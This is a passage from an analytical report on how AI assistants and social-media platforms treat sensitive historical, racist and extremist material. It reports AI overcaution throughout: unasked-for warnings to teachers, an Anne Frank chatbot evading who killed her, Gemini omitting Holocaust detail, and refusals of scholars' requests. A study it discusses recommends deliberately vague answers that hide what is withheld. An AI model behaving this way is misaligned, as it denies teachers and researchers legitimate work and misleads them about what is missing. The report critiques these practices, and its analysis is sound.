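| Whether a high-school teacher would assign the book | 16.8 | 4.2 |
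| A 13-year-old asks whether to read it | 14.5 | 5.0 |
| A parent asks whether to allow a 14-year-old to read it | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Main themes | 3.9 | 0.7 |
| Plot summary | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| Most controversial or explicit scenes | −1.5 | 2.0 |

The question itself almost guarantees a large gap for the catalogue note, because an accurate answer has to include objections to explicit content, and there are usually no similar objections to report for *Jane Eyre*. The result for the lesson plan is more informative. That request is for help with the book's key themes and passages, yet its gap is nearly five times as large as the gap for a plain question about themes. Yu and colleagues infer that a named role, such as teacher or parent, makes the model respond as if its answer will affect a vulnerable reader. A teacher could avoid some warnings by not mentioning the class, but the answer would then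 be less suited to 15-year-olds.

The gap was smaller for the 13-year-old than for the teacher, perhaps because the models also warned the child about more of the unchallenged books. The smaller gap therefore doesn't mean that the models were less careful with the child.

The exact sizes of the gaps should be treated with some caution. They average 9 points across all 17 requests but 11 across the six models, and these averages should be equal because both sets describe the same answers. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, but it is too small to change the overall pattern.

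The study also doesn't show how much of the caution concerns racism, because it gives no separate warning rates for the books challenged over race, which make up only a fifth of the challenged group. Race came up in 30% of answers about challenged books and 14% of answers about the others, while sexual content came up in 87.5% and 44.5%.

Yu and colleagues argue that the models exaggerate how sexual the challenged books are, but the models exaggerated more for the other books. By their estimate, about 65% of the challenged books and 5% of the others contain sexual content. The models overshot by about 23 points for the challenged books and 40 points for the rest. A keyword search can also count a statement that a book has no sexual content. The models seem to bring up sex a great deal when people ask about books, but the evidence that they stigmatise challenged books in particular is weak.

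A warning can help or harm a teacher, depending on what it says. Before assigning *Beloved*, a teacher would want to know that it includes sexual violence, and an American teacher might also welcome notice of what parents could object to. But a lesson plan that treated sexual content as the book's main issue would distract from slavery.

The results also come from American controversies and six commercial models, so they may not apply elsewhere. A German teacher preparing a class on Nazi propaganda would ask about different books and might paste in pages from them.

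### A chatbot playing Anne Frank

Chatbots built for schools can be much more evasive than the general-purpose assistants in that study. The Utah company SchoolAI lets teachers set up chatbots for their classes and offered a collection that played historical figures, including Anne Frank and Martin Luther King Jr. In January 2025 the Berlin historian Henrik Schönemann tested the Anne Frank chatbot. Wilkins reports in *Schools Using AI Emulation of Anne Frank* that the chatbot avoided blaming the Nazis for her death. "Instead of focusing on blame," it began, before asking how history could help to build a more tolerant world. Schönemann wrote that the chatbot "violates every premise of Holocaust-education".

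SchoolAI replied within days in *Strengthening ethical AI in classrooms* (2025), acknowledging that the question "Who killed you?" had produced answers without enough context. One such answer said that Anne Frank had died of illness in a concentration camp, then turned to building a better future. She did die of typhus at Bergen-Belsen, but the answer did not say who had put her there.

SchoolAI blamed its own instructions, which had told the chatbot to keep answers short, stay in character and stick to the lesson's theme. It said it had found nothing in them that would directly minimise historical events. The company has an interest in presenting the problem as a simple oversight, but its explanation is plausible because rewriting the instructions changed the chatbot's answers within about a week. A refusal caused by the underlying model's training would probably have been harder to remove.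 The optimistic tone may still have come from the model.

Staying in character also creates a problem. Anne Frank's diary ends before her arrest, so a chatbot that keeps to her voice must either avoid the question of who was responsible for her death or make up her words. SchoolAI responded by letting its historical chatbots step out of character. The new answer names Bergen-Belsen and describes the family's deportation, and a separate note explains that the Nazi regime orchestrated the Holocaust.

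The new answer still ends with Anne Frank saying that she believed in the goodness of people despite the tragedy. She wrote her famous line about people being good at heart a few weeks before her arrest. The chatbot presents it as her judgment on what happened afterwards, which she never gave. A pupil could easily conclude that she had forgiven her killers.

Other teachers have used the same idea in a more controlled way. Bloomberg Law's *Chatbots and AI Are Pushing the Boundaries Across US Classrooms* (2025) describes Nate Fairchild, who asked eighth-grade students to summarise a disturbing passage from *Night*, Elie Wiesel's Holocaust memoir. He then gave them a chatbot that posed as Wiesel to answer their questions, and asked them to say if it got "weird". The students had Wiesel's own words and a teacher at hand, so a vague answer would have been easier to spot and correct.

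### What pupils lose without the distressing detail

Holocaust educators object to vague answers because specific details make the history believable and explain how it happened. The Forward's *Google is answering search queries with AI now* describes a journalist's 2024 test in which Gemini corrected false claims and condemned the Nazis but left out such details. The reason given in its output was to avoid upsetting her. Gemini also left out personal testimonies, which, according to the article, educators consider among the most effective teaching tools.

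Gemini attributed the persecution of Jews to "propaganda" and a "racist ideology" but did not explain how the propaganda worked, and it refused to describe antisemitic stereotypes in detail. A pupil who has never seen those stereotypes will find them harder to recognise online. Gemini also kept repeating that "many people" had opposed the Nazis, although most historians believe that the great majority of Germans took no part in resistance. UNESCO has also warned that AI may oversimplify the Holocaust.

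More recent work finds similar patterns in other models. In *AI and The Future of Holocaust Research & Memory* (Lee, Ehrenreich and colleagues, 2026), a white paper by Holocaust scholars, a group at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes AI-generated accounts that are often factually correct but omit important information and avoid politically charged terms. The accounts also tend to end with a moral lesson, using stock phrases such as "beacon of hope". The group calls the result "Holocaust vibe", meaning text that has the right mood but lacks a historian's judgement.

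The group attributes most of this to the way language models work. A model predicts what usually comes next, so it tends to produce the typical story rather than an unusual or contradictory one. Popular writing about the Holocaust is full of uplifting endings, and a model could learn these without any safety training. If this is right, loosening the filters would not bring back the detail. The white paper does not compare the same model with and without safety training, so how much each cause contributes is unknown.

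Jan Burzlaff, the historian who found that ChatGPT had left out how a mother gave her daughter drops of her own blood, makes a similar argument in the release published by Scimex. Burzlaff says historians must preserve the breaks and silences in a testimony, which summaries tend to remove. Burzlaff also argues that if AI handles the Holocaust badly, as the most extreme case of suffering in modern history, it will distort subtler histories too. This doesn't necessarily follow, because models may have learned to write about the Holocaust in an especially solemn and formulaic way. They might write more freely about a strike or a famine that fewer people have turned into a moral lesson.

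Teachers can protect the detail by having students study the source before they use AI. In the white paper, the political scientist Alexis Lerner describes such a course, taught at the University of Toronto and the United States Naval Academy. Each student first analyses a recorded testimony from the Shoah Foundation's archive and labels its themes. The class combines these labels into a dataset, then uses machines to extend the work to many more testimonies, with students checking samples. A student who has already worked through one testimony in full can more easily notice what the machine leaves out of another.

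Few pupils seem to depend on chatbots to learn about the Holocaust so far. The UCL Centre for Holocaust Education surveyed 2,778 students in Years 8 to 13, roughly ages 12 to 18, and found that 86.1% had never used one for this purpose. Nearly 60% had come across Holocaust content online without looking for it, and two-thirds of those had seen it on TikTok. If an assistant avoids a pupil's question, the pupil can therefore still come across the subject, and may get an answer from social media instead.

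### Limits for pupils and limits for teachers

There is a good case for stricter limits when the user is a child. A teacher who shows a class a photograph of a mass grave can prepare the pupils, watch their reactions and stop if necessary. A chatbot cannot do this for a 12-year-old alone at home, and it may not have access to the child's age. The history teachers SchoolAI consulted wanted the chatbot to use age-appropriate language and refer pupils to an adult when a question became too complex. These teachers were already customers, so they may not represent teachers in general, but their request is reasonable because a pupil who is referred to a teacher loses little if the teacher then answers the question.

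Some limits also protect other people. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that eight of ten chatbots tested by the Center for Countering Digital Hate helped would-be attackers in more than half of their responses. ChatGPT gave maps of a high school campus to users interested in school violence. A school would want an assistant to refuse that request, and the refusal would not stop anyone from learning about past massacres.

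A filter for pupils can limit graphic detail without limiting the subject. SchoolAI's revised answer says who carried out the Holocaust without describing how people died at Bergen-Belsen, which may suit younger children. The original answer left out who was responsible but was no gentler, since it mentioned both the camp and Anne Frank's death. A setting that suits an 11-year-old would also be a poor one for a 17-year-old writing an essay on genocide.

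The reasons for protecting children do not apply to a teacher preparing a lesson. Someone planning a class on lynching may need to read the worst newspaper reports in full to decide which paragraphs the class can handle and what to say beforehand. If an AI assistant has removed the worst parts, the teacher makes that choice without knowing what is missing. School web filters can create the same problem when they apply one setting to everyone, because blocking an archive of lynching photographs for young children would also block it for the teacher.

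General-purpose assistants don't always separate the two situations. In the study of challenged books, the person asking for the lesson plan was an adult, but mentioning a class still drew many more warnings. A teacher can delete a warning in seconds. Unannounced omissions are harder to deal with, because only a teacher who already knows the source will notice them.

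## What do takedowns and demonetization on social media show?

Social media companies were filtering hateful and violent material years before AI assistants became popular, so the people they penalized have had longer to react. YouTube can remove a video, close a channel or demonetize it, which leaves the videos up but limits or ends their advertising income. It has taken these steps against teachers, journalists and researchers who were documenting prejudice. Most of those who spoke to reporters fought the decision, but a few researchers have said they now publish less.

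### How advertising rules make some subjects costly

In 2017 The Times of London found major brands' advertisements on YouTube videos by neo-Nazi and Islamist groups, and advertisers boycotted the site, as The Markup's *How We Discovered Google’s Social Justice Blocklist for YouTube Ad Placements* (2021) recounts. YouTube then adopted stricter advertising rules on hateful content, but admitted that its systems were not perfect.

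Under YouTube's *Advertiser-friendly content guidelines*, a video can earn full advertising income, limited income or none. One section covers "controversial issues", which include child abuse, sexual abuse, suicide, eating disorders and abortion. Racism, extremism and atrocity come under separate sections on hateful content, violence and sensitive events. The table shows how those sections treat material that a history or news channel might use.

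| Material in an educational, documentary or news video | Advertising income |
|---|---|
| News report on discrimination | Full |
| Racial slur, partly hidden | Full |
| Racial slur, spelled out or spoken in full | Limited |
| Raw footage of someone denying that a tragedy happened | Limited |
| Dead bodies, blurred or without graphic injuries | Full |
| Dead bodies with obvious injuries | Limited |
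| War footage with graphic injury, death or suffering | None |
| The moment of death in an execution | None |

A documentary therefore tends to earn less the more directly it shows what the perpetrators did. The rule on slurs also gives teachers a financial reason to change their vocabulary, since someone who reads a racist pamphlet aloud word for word will earn less than someone who bleeps the slurs. Viewers can usually guess a bleeped word, so they may lose little, but the rule pushes people towards milder versions of their sources, as Penney's conformity theory predicts.

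Creators can't always work out which rule applies. One part of the violence section allows limited income for graphic descriptions of tragedies, while another allows none for graphic accounts of shootings or executions. A survivor's testimony about a massacre could fit either. The section on sensitive events, such as terrorist attacks and mass violence, gives YouTube even more discretion. It may withhold income from any related video, even one with no graphic images, although it may make an exception for news and documentaries.

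Automated systems apply these rules to the title, thumbnail, description and tags as well as the video itself. Creators can ask for a human review. YouTube may also turn off advertising for a whole channel if most of its videos are unsuitable or if it commits repeated, serious violations. Channels that specialize in extremism are therefore at more risk than, say, a history channel with one video on the Ku Klux Klan among a hundred on other subjects, because they rely on YouTube to judge nearly all of their videos correctly.

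Many of YouTube's changes to its advertising rules since 2020 have loosened them, according to its *Upcoming and recent ad guideline updates*. In April 2021 YouTube expanded advertising on educational, documentary and news videos about sensitive events or violent encounters with the police. In September 2023 it allowed full ad income for non-graphic discussion of abortion and adult sexual abuse. It acknowledged that some creators felt they were losing income because they covered subjects that disproportionately affected their own communities. In January 2024 it clarified the wording on sensitive events without changing the policy.

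In January 2026 YouTube began allowing full ad income on non-graphic dramatisations of most controversial issues. The Republic reports that restrictions remain on videos about child abuse, child sex trafficking and eating disorders. The 2023 and 2026 changes did little for people who cover racism or extremism, because other sections of YouTube's rules deal with those subjects.

Frequent revisions can also leave creators following old rules. In June 2020 YouTube warned that disguising a swear word in a title by misspelling it would still reduce a video's income. The current guidelines allow full income for videos with abbreviated or obscured swear words in their titles. The 2020 warning suggests that some creators were already disguising their language, though it concerned swearing, not the vocabulary of racism.

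YouTube dates the changes to its advertising rules, so researchers could study deterrence by comparing videos from before and after a change, such as videos about police violence around April 2021. But a jury also convicted Derek Chauvin of murdering George Floyd that month, which would have led to many more videos whatever the rules were. The September 2023 change might give a clearer result, but it would be about abortion and sexual abuse.

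### History teachers and archive footage

On 5 June 2019 YouTube banned videos that claim one group is superior in order to justify discrimination, including those that glorify Nazi ideology. It also banned denial of well-documented atrocities such as the Holocaust. The same day it closed the channel of Scott Allsop, a history teacher at a British school in Romania, for hate speech. Roberts reports in *Teacher's GCSE history videos banned over 'hate speech'* that Allsop had been posting teaching materials for 15 years. Only a small share of the channel's videos dealt with Nazi Germany, but they included a speech Hitler gave after becoming chancellor and footage of Joseph Goebbels talking about propaganda.

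YouTube restored the channel soon after Allsop appealed and posted about the ban on Twitter. Allsop supported the crackdown on hate speech but argued that teachers can't explain its dangers without showing pupils examples. Another teacher, Richard Jones-Nerzic, had uploaded clips from old documentaries about the rise of Nazism. YouTube removed some and put warnings on others, according to The Times of Israel's *YouTube’s new policy blocks history teachers from uploading Hitler archive clips*.

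Groups that oppose extremism also lost material. *How YouTube Erased History in its Battle Against White Supremacy* (Dwoskin, 2019) reports that YouTube removed a video by the Southern Poverty Law Center, which campaigns against hate groups. YouTube also took down the channel of a California State University centre that studies hate and extremism, then restored it after the Los Angeles Times asked about it. *YouTube Bans and Then Unbans Right Wing Watch* (The Daily Beast) reports that YouTube suspended Right Wing Watch, which exposes right-wing conspiracy theories, and reversed the decision within hours.

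YouTube had said that videos could stay up if they aimed to condemn or expose hate, so at least some of these removals were mistakes under its own rules. Archive clips are harder to judge. YouTube expected uploaders of sensitive material to provide context, but a teacher may do that in the classroom and upload only the speech, leaving a video identical to one a Nazi sympathiser would post.

Allsop assumed that an algorithm had found the videos, but YouTube told Dwoskin that a person had reviewed every video removed in the sweep. If that is true, better software alone would not have prevented the mistakes. The reviewers may have had too little time, or may have watched a clip without looking at the rest of the channel. They may also have disagreed about what belongs on the site, like the users who flagged their neighbours' accounts of racism.

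Allsop said he felt lucky that YouTube had recognised its mistake so quickly, and that many others had not been as fortunate. Reporters are more likely to hear about people who already have an audience, and a reporter's questions can prompt a company to review its decision. The known cases therefore probably make reversals look faster and more common than they are. Both teachers faced obstruction, but there is no sign that either stopped teaching about the Nazis or chose milder material.

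### Journalists who film extremists

Ford Fischer films protests and rallies, including those of extremists, and sells the footage to broadcasters such as CNN and the BBC. On the day YouTube closed Allsop's channel, it emailed Fischer about two videos it had removed. Six minutes later it emailed again to say that his whole channel could no longer earn money. Advertising was one of Fischer's two main sources of income, according to Youn's ABC News report, *Journalist, teacher get caught up in YouTube's struggles with hate speech* (2019). Fischer said the channel still existed but that it had become "financially fruitless to post there".

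When Fischer tried to have the channel reinstated, YouTube replied that several videos, including interviews with white nationalists, broke its rules on hateful content, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2021). YouTube had some reason for concern, because an interview documents an extremist's beliefs but also gives them a platform. But it took seven months to restore the channel's income. Fischer said the suspension cost thousands of dollars that would normally have paid for travel and freelancers.

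Fischer nevertheless kept filming and posting on YouTube. On 6 January 2021 he recorded a crowd in Washington watching Donald Trump's speech before the attack on the Capitol. YouTube approved the video for advertising two days later, removed it on 24 January for advancing false claims of election fraud, and then demonetized the channel again. YouTube said that raw footage needed opposing views or context within the video, because other websites could embed it.

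Hours after Fox News published *YouTube cracking down on independent journalists*, YouTube called the second demonetization "over-enforcement" and restored the channel's income. It did not restore the video, although the BBC had licensed the footage for a documentary series. Fischer believes that YouTube favours large companies. It may, but broadcasters usually add narration, so the rule about context could also explain the difference in treatment.

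These penalties were far more severe than an AI assistant's refusal, yet Fischer did not abandon the subject. He could still earn money from subscribers and broadcasters, and filming extremists was his profession. A freelancer who covers extremists occasionally might have dropped the subject after the first email, and would then be unlikely to appear in a news story about demonetization 19 months later.

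The explanation a company gives may matter as much as the penalty. YouTube also demonetized The Convo Couch, a left-leaning outlet with more than 1,000 videos, for "harmful content", and would not say which videos were responsible. A co-founder complained that YouTube expected the outlet to guess, and so to censor itself. An outlet in that position can follow the rule only by avoiding everything that might have broken it. The hosts said they were considering legal action instead, so the case is evidence that they were under pressure to self-censor, but not that they did so.

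### Racial-justice keywords

Advertisers can choose which YouTube videos carry their ads by searching for a word or phrase. The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, tested this search with terms connected to racial and social justice. It collected 175 suggestions from four advocacy groups and narrowed them to 62. In November 2020 Google's system fully blocked 17 of these and partly blocked three more, or 32% in total. The partly blocked terms were "reparations", "colonialism" and "antifascist".

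Google often let advertisers target YouTube videos using phrases favoured by opponents of these movements. It blocked "Black Lives Matter" and "Black power" but accepted "White lives matter" and "White power", according to The Markup's *Google Blocks Advertisers from Targeting Black Lives Matter YouTube Videos* (2021). It also blocked "Muslim fashion" but not "Christian fashion". Google's policy bars advertisers from targeting people by identity or belief, partly to avoid stigmatising them. This might explain the block on "Muslim fashion", but not why "White power" was available.

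After The Markup sent Google its findings, the company blocked the hateful phrases the reporters had identified. It also blocked another 32 of the justice terms, including "civil rights" and "antiracism", which raised the share of those terms it blocked to 83.9%. The new blocks looked the same as a search with no results, which made further audits harder because outsiders could no longer tell which terms Google was blocking.

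A blocked keyword does not demonetize a video. Google pointed out that videos about Black Lives Matter could still earn advertising income, and The Markup did not measure how much anyone lost. The Markup's list of 62 racial justice terms came from advocacy groups, so the 32% applies only to those terms. Demonetization may also depend on single words. The Markup cites a test in which YouTube creators uploaded thousands of videos and found that the site demonetized those with words such as "gay" and "lesbian". Google denied keeping a list of such words. A classifier could produce the same result without a list, since Hartmann and colleagues found that "gay" raised hate scores in commercial filters.

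The Markup (2021) later interviewed eight creators who said they would leave YouTube over the findings. All had fewer than 2,000 subscribers. Two said the choice was easy because they did not depend on YouTube for income, while others found it harder because no other site could match YouTube's reach. This was mainly a protest against Google's conduct rather than a chilling effect, because fear of a penalty did not drive their decision. They could also keep covering the same subjects elsewhere.

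Jada Jones, a 19-year-old with 20,000 followers who had made a fundraising video about Black Lives Matter, decided to continue. A skincare company had offered her a marketing deal after that video, so the subject could earn her money as well as put some at risk.

### Lost evidence and lost research files

Removing a video can destroy evidence even if it deters nobody. YouTube deleted videos of atrocities by the Assad government during the war in Syria, according to a 2017 New York Times report cited in *Highly nuanced policy is very difficult to apply at scale* (Zelin, 2023). The people who uploaded them had not been deterred, but a court trying those responsible for the atrocities might need the videos, which could be lost if YouTube held the only copy. The most graphic videos are presumably the most likely to be removed, which would leave historians with an unrepresentative record.

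Technology companies find many known extremist files by matching digital fingerprints. Members of an industry group, the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, share a database of these fingerprints. A file's fingerprint stays the same when the file is renamed or shared for research. In April 2022 Zelin, who studies jihadist movements, used Google Drive to send Islamic State videos to a documentary maker. By the next morning Google had sent Zelin 11 emails saying that files broke its rules. This is the simplest form of the use–mention problem, because a researcher's copy of a file can be identical to a propagandist's.

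To find out how often this happened to other researchers, Zelin ran an online survey from 1 to 25 December 2022. He advertised it on Twitter and on Jihadology, his website of jihadist source material. It received 51 replies, but seven came from extremists posing as respondents. Most of the seven were antisemites, and a couple supported the Islamic State. One claimed to have lost 1,488 accounts, a number white supremacists use as a code. Zelin excluded all seven, which left 44 replies.

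About two-thirds of the remaining respondents worked in universities and 16% in journalism. More than a third were graduate students. Nine in ten studied jihadism, nearly half studied the far right, and many studied both. Twenty-five people (56.8%) said they had at some point lost an account or content stored online. The abstract rounds this to "up to 60%".

The next table shows the services that affected at least two respondents. Zelin presents the percentages as shares of those who had lost something, but the table treats them as shares of all 44 respondents because only those shares correspond to whole numbers of people.

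| Service | Respondents affected | Share of all 44 |
|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 14 | 31.8% |
| YouTube | 8 | 18.2% |
| Facebook | 7 | 15.9% |
| Google Drive | 7 | 15.9% |
| Twitter | 6 | 13.6% |
| Dropbox | 5 | 11.4% |
| WhatsApp | 5 | 11.4% |
| Instagram | 2 | 4.5% |

Telegram ranks first largely because of one event in November 2019, when it worked with Europol, the European Union's police agency, to remove Islamic State propaganda and banned dozens of researchers or more in the process. It restored Zelin's account within six hours and then kept a list of approved researchers. Many respondents who answered "yes" may therefore have lost access only briefly.

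The survey can't show how common these losses are among extremism researchers in general. Even if its 44 respondents had been a random sample, the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between about 42% and 70%. People who had lost an account also had more reason to respond. Those who had left Twitter or given up the field were less likely to see the survey, which created some bias in the other direction. Zelin also notes that Twitter may have removed fewer researchers after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022.

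Michael Loadenthal runs the Prosecution Project, which collects data on American criminal cases involving political violence. Google wiped the project's Drive storage and did not answer emails, and the team recovered nothing. Loadenthal said the loss set the work back five months and led some people to quit. Caleb Weiss, an analyst of jihadist groups, lost an entire Google account in 2021, including data sheets for work. Weiss and his colleagues moved to an encrypted storage service, which they found harder to use for joint projects.

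### Researchers who held back

Riccardo Valle, who studies jihadism in Afghanistan and Pakistan, gave Zelin the most direct account of being deterred. In 2021, when Valle had no institutional post, he lost his Facebook and Instagram accounts. He spent a month trying to recover the Facebook account and never received a reply. He later told Zelin that he no longer frequently published or talked about Islamic State propaganda in Afghanistan, because he feared Twitter could suspend him too. He had also stopped posting pictures related to extremism, even with the groups' logos covered.

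Valle says he changed how he carried out a lawful activity because he feared a penalty. Suspensions by one company also seem to have made him more careful on a service owned by another. He shared less publicly, but he stayed in the field and became head of research at The Khorasan Diary. The reduced sharing is a loss to other researchers, who find material and collaborators through such posts, but it is a smaller loss than an abandoned research programme.

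Other respondents gave up on a particular tool or piece of content. YouTube removed videos by the extremism researcher J.M. Berger six times, and he eventually deleted the content himself because it "wasn't worth fighting over". Meili Criezis, a doctoral student, gave up on WhatsApp. WhatsApp banned Zelin four times in 2021 for following jihadist groups without interacting with them. The first ban lasted a couple of hours and the fourth three months. When he returned after the third, 24 of the jihadist accounts he had been following were still active. After the fourth, he stopped following them all.

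Daniele Garofalo, an independent security consultant, described feeling "terrified" of being blocked with every post but kept posting, so fear alone is poor evidence of a chilling effect. Anna Meier, who teaches at the University of Nottingham, worried that students would avoid studying the far right, but mainly because they might break laws against possessing terrorist material. That fear would remain even if platforms removed nothing.

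Zelin's conclusion that researchers will censor themselves more is a reasonable prediction, but the survey does not report how many respondents had already done so. The 56.8% figure measures obstruction, and the evidence of deterrence comes from a handful of people who chose to describe their experience. Without a comparison group, the survey also cannot show how much they would have published if they had kept their accounts.

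### How far the comparison with AI assistants holds

Platforms can cut off a user's income or contact with colleagues, which AI assistants usually cannot. Fischer lost income, and Valle feared losing an account he used to reach other researchers. A historian whose translation Gemini blocks loses neither, and can often try another model within minutes. Even threats to an income or an account did not deter everyone in these cases, so the cases give little support to the idea that ordinary AI refusals drive many scholars away from a subject.

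Other people can also see when a platform penalizes someone. When Twitter suspends a researcher, colleagues notice that the account is gone and often post appeals to restore it, so one suspension can worry a whole field. A refusal in a private chat normally affects one person, unless that person publishes the result, as Tekgürler did. If people learn what is acceptable partly by watching what happens to others, as Penney argues, private refusals should spread caution more slowly than public suspensions do.

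Demonetization and AI filters also affect wording differently. When a YouTube creator bleeps a slur to protect advertising income, the public hears the altered version, but a scholar who paraphrases a slur to get an answer from an AI assistant can restore the original word before publishing. The changed wording would reach readers only if the scholar forgot to restore the original, or had asked for a translation and never knew the original word.

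YouTube's requirement that videos include context also makes less sense for an AI assistant. YouTube wants the explanation in the video itself because strangers may see the video on another website. An assistant's translation goes to the person who asked for it, who already has the source. That person could still publish the translation as propaganda, but an explanatory note in the source would do little to prevent that.

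Google Drive and Dropbox are more like an AI assistant than YouTube is, because researchers use them for private work and can be harmed by a deletion even if they have no audience or advertising income. Between 7 and 12 of Zelin's 44 respondents had lost something on at least one of the two services. Loadenthal's project was damaged because it lost everything in its storage at once. A block on one file would have been only a nuisance, as it was for Zelin and the documentary maker.

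The same difference probably applies to AI assistants, especially for someone who signs in to Gemini with the Google account that holds their research data. If they believe they could lose all of that data by pasting in an Islamic State pamphlet, that belief would be enough to deter them, even if Google never closed an account for that reason. Keeping copies elsewhere would reduce both the risk and the fear.

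Some users would also find it harder than others to recover a wrongly suspended account. Allsop and Fischer had supporters on Twitter and reporters asking questions on their behalf. Zelin had senior contacts at WhatsApp and its parent company and still waited three months after the fourth ban. Valle, working alone, waited a month for a reply from Facebook and never got one. An AI company that handled appeals the same way would give independent researchers and students the most reason to be cautious.

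## Do people avoid these subjects because of AI restrictions?

Penney's 2016 study of Wikipedia predates AI assistants, but it is a good example of before-and-after evidence of deterrence. Research on AI users has mostly measured how much they dislike refusals, so it provides little evidence about whether they avoid these subjects.

### Wikipedia after the surveillance leaks

In June 2013 newspapers began publishing secret documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), about the agency's internet surveillance. Penney studied whether people then read less about terrorism, using 48 English Wikipedia articles that matched terrorism keywords on a US Department of Homeland Security list for monitoring social media. The articles, on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, drew 81 million views between January 2012 and August 2014.

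Penney also paid 415 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring people online. The average rating was 2.62, slightly below the midpoint, so most of the subjects were only mildly sensitive.

Average monthly views fell by about 19% after June 2013. A simple average can't distinguish a sudden drop from a long decline, so Penney fitted one trend line to the months before the leaks and another to the months after:

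views = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × month + *β*₂ × after + *β*₃ × months since the leaks + error

Here "after" is 0 before the leaks and 1 afterwards. *β*₁ is the trend before the leaks, *β*₂ is the sudden change, and *β*₃ is the change in the trend. Penney left out the article on Hamas because two wars in Gaza had sharply increased its views. Views of the other 47 articles had been rising by 41,421 a month before the leaks. They dropped at once by 693,617, or 24%, and then fell by 26,092 a month. With the Hamas article included, the sudden drop was over 30%, but the trend did not change significantly, so the evidence for a lasting decline depends on leaving that article out.

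Penney compared these results with articles that should not have worried anyone.

| Articles | Sudden change in views, June 2013 | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism (47 articles) | −24% | Yes |
| Terrorism, most privacy-sensitive (30) | −26% | Yes |
| Domestic security agencies and related subjects (23) | −19% | No |
| Infrastructure, such as bridges (34) | −2% | No |
| All of English Wikipedia | −15% | Yes |

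A third comparison group, of very popular articles such as the one on *Breaking Bad*, showed no significant drop either.

More than half of the drop for terrorism could reflect the dip across Wikipedia. The domestic security articles fell by nearly as much as the terrorism ones, with a gap of 7 percentage points. When Penney corrected for the tendency of neighbouring months to have similar traffic, the drops were 25% for terrorism and 7% for domestic security, a gap of 18 points. In an earlier doctoral thesis, *Chilling Effects in the Internet Age*, Penney estimated the sudden drop at just under 20% after adjusting for Wikipedia's total traffic.

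The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) praised Penney's careful method, but noted that the study counted only desktop views at a time when readers were moving to phones. The study drew more criticism in a lawsuit against the NSA by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. In *Declaration of Jonathon Penney* (2018), Penney presented the findings as an unpaid expert for Wikimedia. Salzberg, a statistician working for the US government, responded in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg* (2019).

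Salzberg pointed out that views peaked in April 2013, the month of the Boston Marathon bombing, and were already falling in May, before the leaks. Penney's comparison groups can't rule out the bombing as an explanation for this pattern, because it would have drawn readers to articles about car bombs but not to those about bridges. Penney replied that a break in June fitted the data better than a break in nearby months. Salzberg objected that none of the models Penney compared allowed for the bombing or for other news.

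Salzberg also criticised the study for not adjusting for the summer, when students use Wikipedia less, or for the move to phones. Phones accounted for about 12% of Wikipedia's views in January 2012 and 32% in August 2014. If total views had stayed the same, that shift alone would have cut desktop views by 23%. It was too gradual to explain a sudden drop in June, but it could help explain the decline afterwards. In Salzberg's later data, roughly adjusted for phones, views of the terrorism articles in 2015 and 2016 were at least as high as in 2012 to 2014. Terrorist attacks in 2015 and 2016 attracted readers, though, so some people could still have been avoiding the subject.

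The study is reasonable evidence of a short-lived chilling effect, but weak evidence of a lasting one. Penney cites two other studies of the same period. One found that Google searches for sensitive terms fell by about 5%, and the other found that changes in people's privacy habits "faded quickly". Even if Penney's figure of a 24% drop is right, about three-quarters of the reading continued. People were also responding to surveillance by a government that could prosecute them, so the drop is a poor guide to how many people a refused prompt would deter.

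### How people react to refusals

Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two AI models and choose the better answer. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, labelled 3,500 answers by hand, trained a classifier on them to recognise refusals, and applied it to nearly 50,000 of these contests. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to current data, won 16% of the time, and refusals on ethical grounds won 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of their contests against ordinary answers.

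Users were more forgiving of a refusal when the question was highly sensitive, for example about something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed their question. A stock apology is therefore likely to annoy a historian more than a refusal that mentions the document. But Arena users always have a second answer in front of them and lose nothing by choosing it. Their votes show that people prefer an answer to a refusal, but not whether they would ask a similar question the next day.

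Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, came slightly closer to measuring avoidance by asking people how willing they would be to use the model again. They gave 480 participants eight exchanges each, a total of 3,840 ratings. Each exchange came with an invented motive, which could be benign or malicious. For one question about classic jokes, the participant was either compiling a light-hearted book or looking for material to offend people. The model then did one of five things:

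- refused flatly;
- refused and explained why;
- offered a safer topic;
- complied partially, with general information but no usable detail;
- complied in full.

Participants liked full compliance best, even when their assigned motive was malicious. Partial compliance came next, and reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The assigned motive made almost no difference to participants' reactions, which depended most on whether the answer matched what they had expected.

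Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance, which they define as an answer that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete, with no notice that anything has been withheld. Current models rarely use this form of soft moderation. It may suit someone with a casual question about a dangerous subject, but for a scholar it would often be worse than a refusal. A historian who received a vague summary of a massacre might not realise that they needed to look elsewhere. If AI companies adopted the recommendation, complaints would probably fall while the damage to research increased.

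People's stated willingness to use a model again is also weak evidence of whether they will. The participants were paid to play a role, and none of them needed the answer for their own work. Penney's thesis discusses a similar problem in research on privacy, where people often express concerns but don't act on them.

### Stored conversations, suspensions and the police

A refusal does the user little harm, but AI companies also store conversations, suspend accounts and sometimes contact the police. According to both Schauer and Penney, personal threats of this kind should deter people most.

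The most relevant interviews are about sexual and reproductive health, not prejudice. *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 18 people who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Half lived in states that ban abortion. Participants worried about government surveillance, profiling, and companies using their conversations to train models, and they feared prosecution or harassment if the conversations became public. Most accepted these risks because the chatbots were useful. The main exception was abortion. Some also held back about other stigmatised subjects, such as sexually transmitted infections.

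If scholars of prejudice behave similarly, they will use AI freely for most of their work and hesitate over the few materials that could get them into trouble, such as terrorist manuals. But the comparison is loose, because the interviewees revealed facts about their own bodies, while a historian usually pastes in someone else's words. The study also included only people who had already used a chatbot for this purpose, so it missed anyone too frightened to try.

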